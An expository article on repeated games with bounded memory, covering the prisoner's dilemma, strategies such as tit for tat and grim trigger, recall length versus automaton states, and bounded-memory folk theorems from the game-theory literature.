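# Bounded memory and limited strategy storage in repeated games

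## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means for a strategy to survive

In a repeated game, the same players play many times and learn after each round what everyone did. This lets them reward cooperation and punish its absence. Much of the classical theory assumes that a player remembers every earlier round and can follow any rule, however long. Work on bounded memory instead assumes abilities that a person, an animal or a small computer program could have. A player may recall only the last few rounds, follow only simple rules, or keep only a handful of rules to choose among. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma.

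### The game and its payoffs

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs for each combination of choices, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation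 the best that the pair can do together. With these payoffs, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The colleagues did not defect in every round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the written comments that the mathematician John Nash sent on the result. Nash saw that in a game with no fixed end, two players can keep cooperating if each threatens to stop cooperating for good after a defection. He also doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred rounds, so limits on what players can work out have been part of the subject from the start.

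Many papers use a special case called the donation game. A cooperator gives up c and the other player gets b, where b is greater than c, while a defector gives up nothing and gives nothing. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe the simplest form of cooperation as paying a cost to help somebody else. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so with b = 3 and c = 1 they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. A cooperator in the donation game gives up c whatever the other player does. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector, so a result for one game may not hold in the other.

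Comparing outcomes in long games requires reducing each stream of payoffs to a single number. This can be the average payoff per round as the number of rounds goes to infinity, or the discounted payoff, in which each round counts δ times as much as the round before. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ puts it on the scale of a single round, so that 3 in every round is worth 3. δ can also represent the probability that another round follows, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9. A gain in one early round raises the discounted payoff but not the long-run average. For example, a player who gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round has an average payoff of 1, but a discounted payoff of 1.4 when δ is 0.9.

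### Strategies

A history is the record of what both players did in every previous round. A strategy is a rule that gives an action after every possible history, including histories that the rule would never bring about. A three-round game has 2²¹ strategies, about two million, because a strategy chooses one of two actions after each of 21 histories. One of these histories (the empty one) is possible before the first round, four before the second and sixteen before the third. For ten rounds, the number of strategies has more than 100,000 digits.

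Five simple ones come up again and again:

- Always defect: defect in every round.
- Always cooperate: cooperate in every round.
- Tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous action.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever.
- Win-stay lose-shift: cooperate first, then repeat the last action if it earned T or R and change it if it earned P or S.

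Any two of the four strategies that begin by cooperating will cooperate with each other in every round, earning 18 points each over six rounds. An observer can tell them apart only when someone defects, as in these two six-round matches against always defect (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Match | Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tit for tat | C | D | D | D | D | D | 5 |
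| | Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 10 |
| Second | Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | C | D | C | D | 3 |
| | Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 18 |

Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses the first round and then matches its opponent. A win-stay lose-shift player counts the 1 point from mutual defection as a loss, so they switch back to cooperating every second round, and the defector collects 5 points each time.

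### Equilibrium and the folk theorem

A best response is a strategy whose payoff against the opponent's strategy is at least as high as any other's. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, because a player who cooperates loses a point and the opponent still defects.

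Suppose both players use grim trigger, so each gets 3 a round. If one player defects, they get 5 once, but the other player then defects forever, and the best response is to keep defecting too, for 1 a round. The discounted payoff of this deviation is 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, which is at most 3 when δ is at least 1/2. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium strategy whenever the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop.

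Tit for tat works only with more patient players. An opponent can defect, cooperate once to regain its cooperation, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That stream is worth 5/(1 + δ), which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when δ is below 2/3. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls a strategy a partner if it never defects first and full cooperation is a best response to it. Both strategies are partners when δ is above 2/3. Always cooperate never defects first, but it is not a partner because the best response to it is to defect.

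These equilibria are a tiny sample. Theorists describe the full range using the punishment level, the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this level is P, here 1, because a player can get no more than 1 against constant defection and no less than 1 by constantly defecting. According to the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it, a Nash equilibrium can give players any feasible payoffs above their punishment levels if they are patient enough. Payoffs are feasible if they are a weighted average of the payoffs in the table's cells.

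Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the classical proof in a few lines, using the same logic as grim trigger. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the punishment level forever. A patient player will not accept that in exchange for one good round. The agreed pattern need not be fair. Ann and Bob could cooperate for three rounds, let Ann defect while Bob cooperates in the fourth, and start again. Ann would average 3.5 per round and Bob 2.25. Bob would prefer better terms, but refusing these would leave him with only 1 per round.

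A small increase in players' patience can create many new equilibria. In one prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, defecting every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and many others appear at exactly 1/2. Even then, the theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, a point also made in the literature review of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026).

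All the cooperative equilibria depend on memory. If players forgot everything between rounds, a defection would have no consequences in later rounds, and the only equilibrium would be to defect in every round. A player using grim trigger needs to remember only whether the other player has ever defected, but must still be able to act on that a thousand rounds later. Ann and Bob also have to know which round of their four-round cycle they are in.

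Making threats credible can require more memory. In some games, punishing an opponent for ever also hurts the punisher, who might prefer not to carry out the threat. For two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by limiting the punishment to a set number of rounds, which the players have to count before returning to the agreed pattern. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect for ever.

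### Three meanings of survival

Writers may use different tests when they call a strategy successful or say that it survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, divide earlier research into studies of which strategies can form a Nash equilibrium, which can emerge and persist in an evolving population, and which score best in a tournament. In a typical evolutionary model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and new strategies occasionally appear. In a tournament, every strategy in a fixed set plays every other, and the one with the highest average score wins.

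Tit for tat can be an equilibrium strategy and still fail in an evolving population. If δ = 0.9 and everyone plays tit for tat, everyone earns 3, and a newcomer who always defects earns only 1.4. But a newcomer who always cooperates also earns 3, so nothing drives that strategy out, and its share may grow by chance. A defector gets 5 from each unconditional cooperator. Once these cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 3 and defection spreads. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which always defect can displace tit for tat only after always cooperate has spread.

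Always defect has a similar weakness. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 0.9 while they earn 1, which is why always defect is an equilibrium strategy. A group of tit-for-tat players does better because they earn 3 when they meet each other. With δ still at 0.9, tit for tat earns more than always defect once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%. The equilibrium test covers only one player changing strategy alone, not a group that arrives together.

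Win-stay lose-shift has the opposite record. A player who always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages exactly 3, the same as cooperating. With discounting, the stream is worth slightly more than 3 because the 5 comes first (about 3.1 at δ = 0.9), so at these payoffs win-stay lose-shift fails the equilibrium test for every δ below 1. Yet in simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1993, strategies close to it came to dominate most of the populations that settled into cooperation. The two results are compatible because an equilibrium has to withstand the best possible deviation, while players in those simulations made occasional mistakes and faced only rivals that were introduced at random.

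Mistakes matter even more for grim trigger. In the economist Bruce Linster's simulations of simple strategies that never made mistakes, grim trigger usually grew to more than half of the population. It did poorly in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, probably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, because one accidental defection between two grim-trigger players leads to a long run of mutual defection. Grim trigger also finished only seventh of fifteen in the first of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, according to the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, which lists it as Grudger.

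Tournament scores depend heavily on which strategies enter. Suppose always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate play six-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves. Always defect wins with 46 points, ahead of tit for tat with 41 and always cooperate with 36. If grim trigger replaces always cooperate, always defect drops to 26 and comes last, while the other two tie on 41.

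Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments even though, as García and Traulsen point out, it can never beat its opponent in an individual match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It wins tournaments by scoring well in many matches with cooperative partners. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with the original programs and concluded that the field had been especially favourable to tit for tat.

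All of these results also depend on which strategies players can use. Players may be able to recall only recent rounds, follow only simple rules, or store only a few rules. A player who cannot condition on the whole past loses some ways of punishing, so an equilibrium that relied on them may no longer hold. The same limit can also create an equilibrium by removing the only profitable deviation.

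## Three ways to measure a strategy's memory

Theorists can measure a strategy's memory in three ways. The first is the number of recent rounds the strategy takes into account, and the second is the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed both for repeated games in a 1981 survey. *Should I Remember More Than You?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený) lists that survey first among works on bounded recall, and *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) credits it with the idea of using machines to tell simple strategies from complicated ones. The third measure, from computer science, is the number of bits a program must hold while it plays the strategy. All three describe a single strategy, so a cap on how many strategies a player can keep is a separate limit.

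### Recall length

A memory-n strategy depends only on what both players did in the last n rounds. It assigns an action, or a probability of cooperating, to each possible record of those rounds. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ⁿ records, which is four for n = 1 and sixteen for n = 2. A strategy's recall length is the smallest n for which it is a memory-n strategy. Always defect has recall length 0, while tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift have recall length 1. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, has recall length 2. Some strategies have no finite recall length. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) gives the example of Go by Majority, which cooperates if the other player has cooperated in at least half of all rounds so far.

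A reactive-n strategy depends only on the other player's last n actions, so it needs 2ⁿ entries instead of 4ⁿ. A counting strategy depends only on how many of those n actions were cooperative, so it needs n + 1 entries. Glynatsi and colleagues, who study both kinds, write tit for two tats as (1, 1, 1, 0), the probabilities of cooperating after the other player's last two actions were CC, CD, DC and DD. The entries for CD and DC are equal, so tit for two tats is also a counting strategy. A self-reactive-n strategy depends only on the player's own last n actions.

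The next table gives the number of deterministic strategies (those that never randomise) of each kind. The formulas are 2 to the power 4ⁿ for memory-n strategies, 2 to the power 2ⁿ for reactive-n strategies and 2ⁿ⁺¹ for counting strategies.

| n | Memory-n | Reactive-n | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 | 16 |

(Glynatsi and colleagues print the memory-two figure as 64,536, which is a misprint.)

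These counts leave out the opening moves. A rule based on the last n rounds doesn't specify a move until n rounds have been played. Levínský and colleagues deal with this by giving the player an invented history of n rounds from before the game. A tit-for-tat player, for example, starts as if the other player had just cooperated. Glynatsi and colleagues leave the opening moves unspecified, because they rarely affect the average payoff in an endless game without discounting. If players choose an opening action, the four reactive-one rules become eight strategies. According to Aumann and Sorin's *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989), Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, used these eight strategies in 1978 in an early model of the prisoner's dilemma with limited recall.

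### The smallest automaton

An automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, plus an action rule and a transition rule. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman writes f(q) for the action in state q, and g(q, b) for the state that follows q when the other player plays b. If the start state is q₁, the player plays f(q₁) in the first round. Once the other player's action b is known, the automaton moves to g(q₁, b), which determines the action for the second round, and so on. The transition rule can ignore the player's own action because the state already determines it.

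This automaton plays tit for two tats:

| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

The strategy becomes much harsher if the automaton stays in state 2 when the other player cooperates and never leaves state 3. The player then overlooks the other's first defection but defects forever after the second, no matter how many rounds separate the two.

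The size of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays it, since adding states to an automaton need not change how it plays. This number equals the number of different continuation strategies, which are the rules for the rest of the game that the strategy leaves the player with after each history. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives the example of *tit for tat*, which leaves the same continuation strategy after two rounds of mutual cooperation as after the three rounds (D, C), (C, D), (C, C). In both cases the player cooperates now and copies the other player from then on. After any history in which the other player has just defected, the player defects now and copies from then on. Tit for tat has only these two continuation strategies, so its smallest automaton has two states.

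Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define the complexity of a strategy as the number of different continuation strategies it can leave after a history of play, and observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays the strategy. Neyman states a version of the same result as a proposition. An automaton's state determines everything it will do from then on, so two histories that leave different continuation strategies must lead to different states. The automaton therefore needs at least as many states as there are continuation strategies. That many are also enough, because the continuation strategies can themselves serve as the states. Each one specifies an action for the current round, and the other player's action determines which one comes next.

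Go by Majority has infinitely many continuation strategies, so no finite automaton can play it in an infinitely repeated game. If the opponent has cooperated ten more times than it has defected, the player will tolerate more defections than if the difference were two, and this difference can grow without limit.

### Where recall and states disagree

The table below compares the two measures for players who never make mistakes. Recall length appears twice because it can depend on whether players remember their own moves.

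| Strategy | States | Recall length, both players' moves | Recall length, other player's moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Tit for two tats | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect for ever after the second defection | 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Cooperate if the other player did so in at least two of the last three rounds | 6 | 3 | 3 |

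A win-stay lose-shift player who remembers both moves of the last round cooperates if they were the same and defects if they were different. A player who sees only the other player's moves has to work out their own last action, which depended on the round before, and so on back to the start. Because the player switches actions after each defection by the other player and repeats their last action after each cooperation, they cooperate whenever the other player has defected an even number of times. A defection in the first round therefore still matters in the thousandth. Aumann and Sorin count only the other player's moves, so by their definition win-stay lose-shift has no finite recall length. Similarly, a grim trigger player who remembers defecting in the last round knows that the punishment has begun, but one who sees only the other player's moves has to remember the defection that triggered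 it.

No finite recall is enough to play the strategy that defects for ever after the second defection, even if the player remembers both players' moves. Suppose the other player defects in the first round, both players then cooperate for a hundred rounds, and the other player defects again. The player must now defect for ever. Without the first-round defection, the player would keep cooperating, but the last hundred rounds would look exactly the same. The same argument works for any number of rounds. Three states, however, are enough to play this strategy.

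Ben-Porath considers the main difference between the two limits to be that a player with bounded recall can use only recent information, whereas an automaton has some choice about what to keep. He thinks a player who can take in very little information can often still remember a particular fact easily, even an old one. His example is a strategy that punishes a first-round defection for ever, but punishes later defections only until the other player cooperates again. He says this strategy needs three states, but it needs four: one for the first round, one for normal cooperation, one for temporary punishment and one for permanent punishment.

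The last strategy in the table is easy to describe but hard for an automaton to implement. It is a counting strategy, so the player's choice depends only on how many times the other player cooperated in the last three rounds. But to update that count after each round, the player also has to know which action is about to drop out of the three-round window. The automaton therefore has to keep track of the order of recent moves, even though the order doesn't affect the choice.

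### Converting one measure into the other

A player who recalls n rounds can treat each possible record of those rounds as a state, so a memory-n strategy that starts from an invented history needs at most 4ⁿ states. A player who makes no mistakes needs at most half that number, or two states when n = 1, because they need to know only the latest n − 1 rounds and what to do now.

Conversely, every strategy with one or two states has a recall length of at most 1. If an automaton needs both of its states, they must prescribe different actions, so the player's last action is enough to identify which state the automaton was in. Unlimited recall therefore requires at least three states. Exactly 26 strategies have one or two states. The sixteen memory-one rules, each with two possible opening actions, give 32 combinations, but four of these amount to always cooperating and another four to always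 defecting.

Adding rounds of recall increases the number of possible strategies much faster than adding states does. An automaton of size m has 2ᵐ possible action rules and m²ᵐ possible transition rules once the start state is fixed. With three states, there are 5,832 combinations, many of which play the same strategy. Three rounds of recall allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rules.

The smallest automaton often has far fewer than the maximum of 4ⁿ states. In *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, Murase and Baek (2019) find it with a standard method from computer science. They start with one state for each record and group the records by whether the player cooperates or defects next. If the same action by the other player would take two members of a group to different groups, they separate those two. They repeat this until no group needs dividing, and each remaining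 group becomes one state. For tit for tat, with the player's own action written first, the groups {CC, DC} and {CD, DD} need no further division. The method reduces tit for two tats from sixteen states to three. In a three-player game where people choose whether to contribute to a common pot, it reduced one strategy with three rounds of recall from 512 records to ten states.

Finding the recall length of a given automaton takes more work, because the number of states does not reveal it. Gaffney and colleagues look for two runs of play that appear identical but lead to different responses. Their algorithm has four steps:

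1. Remove any state that the automaton cannot reach from its start state.
2. List every pair of different states in which the player's last action and the other player's next action could be the same.
3. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if the same moves could take both runs from the first pair to the second.
4. Find the longest path that ends at a pair of states with different responses to the other player.

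The recall length is the number of pairs on that path plus one. If the path contains a loop, two runs can look the same for any number of rounds, and recall is unlimited. The strategy that defects forever after the second defection has such a loop under mutual cooperation, because a player who has seen one defection and a player who has seen none can both keep cooperating indefinitely. If an automaton never needs to tell two states apart, there is no path, and the algorithm checks directly whether the recall length is 0 or 1. The algorithm's running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of states. A simpler method, which traces every possible sequence of past moves, can take exponentially long and never finishes when recall is unlimited.

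Gaffney and colleagues applied the algorithm to 17 automata in the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies. Thirteen had unlimited recall, including four with only two states. These four do not contradict the three-state minimum because Gaffney and colleagues define automata differently. They attach actions to transitions, so a player can respond differently to cooperation and defection from the same state. Tit for tat therefore needs one state instead of two, and the sizes in their table are not directly comparable with Neyman's.

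### Allowing for mistakes

A player who sometimes makes mistakes may need extra states. Murase and Baek give the example of a memory-two strategy, TFT-ATFT ("tit for tat, anti-tit for tat"). It plays tit for tat until the player makes a mistake, then briefly does the reverse to restore cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it and Ann defects by accident. Both defect in the next round, then Ann cooperates while Bob defects, and after that they both cooperate again.

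If neither player ever made a mistake, this strategy would be the same as tit for tat and would need two states. Murase and Baek's simplified automaton has four because it includes the states that follow a mistake. It still leaves out some information about mistakes, and the complete version has six. The number of continuation strategies in the theorem also depends on which histories are included. Neyman includes only histories in which the player has followed the strategy, which gives two continuation strategies here. Kalai and Stanford include every history, even those in which the player deviated, which gives six.

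Mistakes can also make a strategy with few states require unlimited recall. Players who use contrite tit for tat track whether each of them is in good or bad standing, so that someone who defected by accident does not answer retaliation with another defection. Murase and Baek report that this strategy has four states but no finite recall length, because the current standings may depend on a mistake made long ago.

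### Bits of memory

Counting states can also hide large differences between strategies. O'Connell and Stearns (2003), in *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, consider the number of states a very poor measure of complexity. They prefer to count the bits a computer must store while running a program, excluding the program's instructions. Tracking the current state of an m-state automaton takes log₂ m bits, and remembering n rounds of the prisoner's dilemma takes 2n bits. A program may also have to store other information, such as a long list of planned moves.

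O'Connell and Stearns illustrate the point with three programs for matching pennies, a game in which both players choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Program A plays heads once every 2²⁰ rounds (about a million) and tails otherwise. Program B repeats a random list of 2²⁰ heads and tails. Program C plays heads for the first 2²⁰ rounds, then copies what the other player did 2²⁰ rounds earlier. The table adds their approximate recall lengths, counting both players' moves.

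| Program | States | Bits | Recall length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2²⁰ | 20 | About a million |
| B | 2²⁰ | Over a million | About 40 |
| C | 2 to the power 2²⁰ | Over a million | About a million |

Programs A and B have the same number of states, but A needs only a 20-bit counter, while B has to store the whole list. B and C need about the same amount of memory, but C has exponentially more states because what it stores depends on the other player. Recall length gives another ranking. A player who used A but could not count would have to look back about a million rounds to see when they last played heads. With B, players can usually find their place in the list from their own last forty or so moves, because a random list of about a million moves rarely repeats a sequence longer than that.

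Most of the theory nevertheless uses states, and some models penalize players for each one. O'Connell and Stearns acknowledge that automata are appealing because they choose each action in a single step and need no further resources once they are running. In a game of fixed length, a program that stores a count in bits can be far more compact. For example, Go by Majority, which no finite automaton can play indefinitely, needs only an 11-bit counter for a thousand rounds.

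## What players can sustain when they recall only the last few rounds

Patient players with unlimited recall can sustain any feasible payoffs above their punishment levels. Aumann suggested in his 1981 survey that limiting memory might narrow this range. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) proves that players who recall only a fixed number of rounds can still sustain almost all of these payoffs. The difficulty is that players have to work out from those rounds alone whether they are following the agreed pattern or punishing someone, and whom they are punishing.

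### A cycle that two rounds of recall can protect

Suppose Ann and Bob agree to cooperate for two rounds, both defect in the third, and then start again. Each averages 2.33 per round. They can't play this cycle if they recall only the last round, because after a round in which both cooperated, they can't tell whether to cooperate again or defect. If they recall the last two rounds, they can use the rule below. In each pair of letters, Ann's action comes first, so DC means Ann defected and Bob cooperated.

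| Last two rounds | What both do next |
|---|---|
| DD, CC | Cooperate |
| CC, CC | Defect |
| CC, DD | Cooperate |
| Any of the other 13 records | Defect |

If Ann defects in the second round of the cycle, the record becomes CC, DC and both players defect. The record is then DC, DD, so they defect again, and it becomes DD, DD and stays there. By then they have forgotten what Ann did, but two mutual defections in a row never occur in the cycle, so they can still tell that the agreement has broken down. Ann cannot restore it alone, because both players must cooperate to produce a CC round. She gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worse than keeping to the cycle if δ is above about 0.66.

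The punishment need not last for ever. Suppose the agreement is to cooperate in every round, and the players cooperate after CC, CC, after DD, DD and after DD, CC, but defect after any other record. A defection then leads to two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. The defector gets 5, 1, 1 instead of 3, 3, 3, which does not pay if δ is above 0.62. The same rule with one round of recall is win-stay lose-shift, whose single round of punishment is too short at these payoffs. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, state the general result for two players: if they are patient enough, a rule of this kind can sustain any single pair of actions that gives both of them more than their punishment levels. (Their one-sentence description of the rule leaves out mixed records like DD, CC, without which the players would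 go back to punishing after one round of cooperation.)

### When a departure looks like the agreement

These rules work because the two players' actions always match under these agreements and differ whenever one player departs alone. Other agreements include rounds in which the actions differ. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other, playing CD, DC, CD, DC and so on, for an average payoff of 2.5 each. They recall the last three rounds, continue the alternation if all three fit it, and otherwise defect.

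This is a Nash equilibrium between patient players, since anyone who breaks the pattern faces permanent defection. But it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires that players want to follow their strategies after every possible history, even one that should never occur. Suppose the last three rounds were DD, CD, DC. The DD does not fit the pattern, so both players should defect. If Ann cooperates instead, she gives up only one point in that round, and the last three rounds become CD, DC, CD. The players no longer remember the DD, so the punishment ends, the alternation resumes, and Ann collects 5 in the next round.

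The players could change the rule to resume the alternation after DD, CD, DC. But then Bob has a reason to cooperate one round earlier, after DD, CD, because doing so produces the record that ends the punishment. Each further change moves the problem back another round, until the rule contains no punishment. Players would then defect whenever it was their turn to cooperate. Barlo and colleagues show that the same argument works for any finite recall length, so longer memory alone does not help.

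With three or more players, it can also be unclear whom to punish. In another of Barlo and colleagues' examples, Ann, Bob and Carol each have three actions, α, β and γ, and agree that everyone will play γ. To punish one of them, the other two play α, to which the best reply is β. Each player would rather see someone else punished. Suppose players recall only the last n rounds, and everyone played α in all of them. Any of the three could have caused this by refusing to play β during their own punishment. If the strategy prescribes punishing Bob, Ann can escape her punishment by playing α for n rounds, after which the others punish Bob instead. If it prescribes a return to the agreement, any of the three can escape punishment in the same way. With unlimited recall, players can trace events forward from the first round and always know who last departed from the strategy.

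### Signals built into the agreement

Barlo and colleagues solve both problems by adding sequences of actions from which players can tell where they are in the game. They compare these signals to rituals that players must perform every so often to coordinate what comes next. Once players have seen a complete signal, they can forget everything before it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal is at least two rounds of CC, followed by at least one of DD. To come close to the payoffs from alternation, Ann and Bob can play CC, CC, DD, then DC ten times and CD ten times, and start again. Each earns 57 points in 23 rounds, or 2.48 per round. If they recall the last 24 rounds, they can always see the latest signal and check whether every round since then fits the cycle. If any round does not fit, both defect until they recall only mutual defection, then begin a new cycle.

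Both parts of the signal are necessary. If a single CC were enough, Ann could cooperate in the last of her ten DC rounds and produce the signal herself. The players would begin a new cycle, and Bob would never get his ten rounds. Without the DD, Ann could cooperate in what should be the first DC round. The last two rounds would still both be CC, so Bob would not punish her, and she could repeat this forever and earn 3 per round. A DD round prevents this because neither player can turn it into CC alone.

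With more players, each path of play needs its own signal. The players choose two combinations of actions, with every player's action differing between the two, and the number of times they repeat one combination identifies the path. In a three-player game, two, three or four repetitions signal the punishment of the first, second or third player, and five signal the agreed path. Six, seven or eight signal the start of the path that follows the first, second or third player's punishment and rewards the others for carrying out that punishment. If a player refuses to take part in the signal for their own punishment, the others continue it, and each refusal makes the punishment longer.

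Under the theorem, for any margin of error ε, there is a recall length and a level of patience δ at which a subgame-perfect equilibrium can come within ε of any feasible payoffs at or above the players' punishment levels. The same recall length works for all of these payoffs and for all higher values of δ. Some error is unavoidable, because players who recall only n rounds and never randomise must eventually repeat themselves. The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, and players do not need to know the date or talk to each other. For two players, it requires only that some feasible outcome gives both of them more than their punishment levels. For three or more, it must be possible to vary each player's payoff independently, so that one player can be punished without punishing everyone.

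The 2011 version defines punishment levels for players who do not randomise. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, extend the result to the lower levels that randomised punishment sometimes makes possible. According to *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013), bounded recall lets players in some games push an opponent below the one-shot punishment level, even when everyone has the same recall length.

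How much players need to remember also depends on how much they can express in one round. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that remembering one round is enough if players have a rich range of actions. Two firms setting prices, for instance, could record the whole history in tiny differences in the latest price. Players who can only cooperate or defect have to spread their signals over several rounds.

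Cooperation would also be easier to sustain if players knew the round number. Mailath and Olszewski let players set aside certain rounds in advance for announcements. In the prisoner's dilemma, both could cooperate in every hundredth round if nobody had broken the agreement since the last announcement, and defect if someone had. Neither player could fake a joint announcement of cooperation. Mailath and Olszewski use this method to prove a general folk theorem for three or more players. Barlo and colleagues object that such players must still track the round number, which grows without limit.

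### Noisy observation

In all these results, players see exactly what the others did. *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring* (Cole and Kocherlakota, 2001) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only a public signal that depends partly on chance. In some versions of this game, unlimited memory allows other equilibria, but with finite memory the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, no matter how patient the players are or how many rounds they recall.

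The cycle of two cooperative rounds and one defection was protected because each mutual defection showed the players that they were still in a punishment. If players see only noisy signals, they lose this protection, because a run of mutual defections can by chance look like cooperation. Grim trigger therefore no longer works with one round of recall, and Hörner and Olszewski (2006) point out in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* that it does not have finite memory in this setting.

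But the breakdown of cooperation also depends on two other features of Cole and Kocherlakota's model. They consider only strategies in which both players choose the same action after every history, which rules out punishing one player while rewarding the other. Their signals also fail a standard condition that lets players tell which of them defected. Hörner and Olszewski drop the restriction to identical actions, assume more informative signals, and recover a folk theorem with finite memory. In the published version, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (2009), they call Cole and Kocherlakota's result an artefact of a further restriction.

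In their construction, players alternate between long phases of ordinary play and shorter phases in which they use their actions to communicate what should happen next. They repeat each message enough times to overcome the noise and can then forget the history behind it. The 2006 proof requires at least as many possible signals as combinations of actions (four in the prisoner's dilemma), and a random draw that all players see in each round. The recall length in the proof grows without limit as δ approaches 1, whereas with perfect observation one recall length works for all sufficiently patient players. Hörner and Olszewski did not know whether a fixed length would be enough under noise.

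### When forgetting favours cooperation

The folk theorem allows both good and bad outcomes. Aumann and Sorin look for conditions that rule out the bad ones and find that bounded recall can help. They study two-player games of common interest, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing B in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though both would be better off with A.

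Aumann and Sorin add a small probability that each player is an automaton with a fixed strategy. The automata have bounded recall of the other player's actions, and for each action there is a possible automaton that always plays it. If this probability is small enough, and either the game is long enough or the players are patient enough, an equilibrium without randomisation exists, and every such equilibrium gives both players close to the best payoff.

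To see why, suppose Ann and Bob are in a poor equilibrium. Ann could start choosing A in every round, as one of the automata would. Bob would conclude that she was an automaton and experiment to find out which one. He would lose only a limited amount of payoff by experimenting, because an automaton with bounded recall soon forgets his experiments. He would learn that A is the best reply, and both would then earn close to 2 per round. Ann therefore gains by deviating, so the poor outcome cannot have been an equilibrium.

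The argument fails if an automaton can punish a single action for ever. In an example from Aumann and Sorin, the best outcome pays each player 3, but the players remain at an outcome that pays each of them 2. Ann could switch to her part of the better outcome, but Bob would not respond, because he fears that she may be an automaton that plays this way until he responds and then punishes him for ever. Switching would leave Ann with only 1, so she does not try. This automaton needs just two states, so limiting the number of states cannot replace limiting recall. The theorem also fails if players recall their own actions, because they can then keep punishing by repeating what they did in the previous round.

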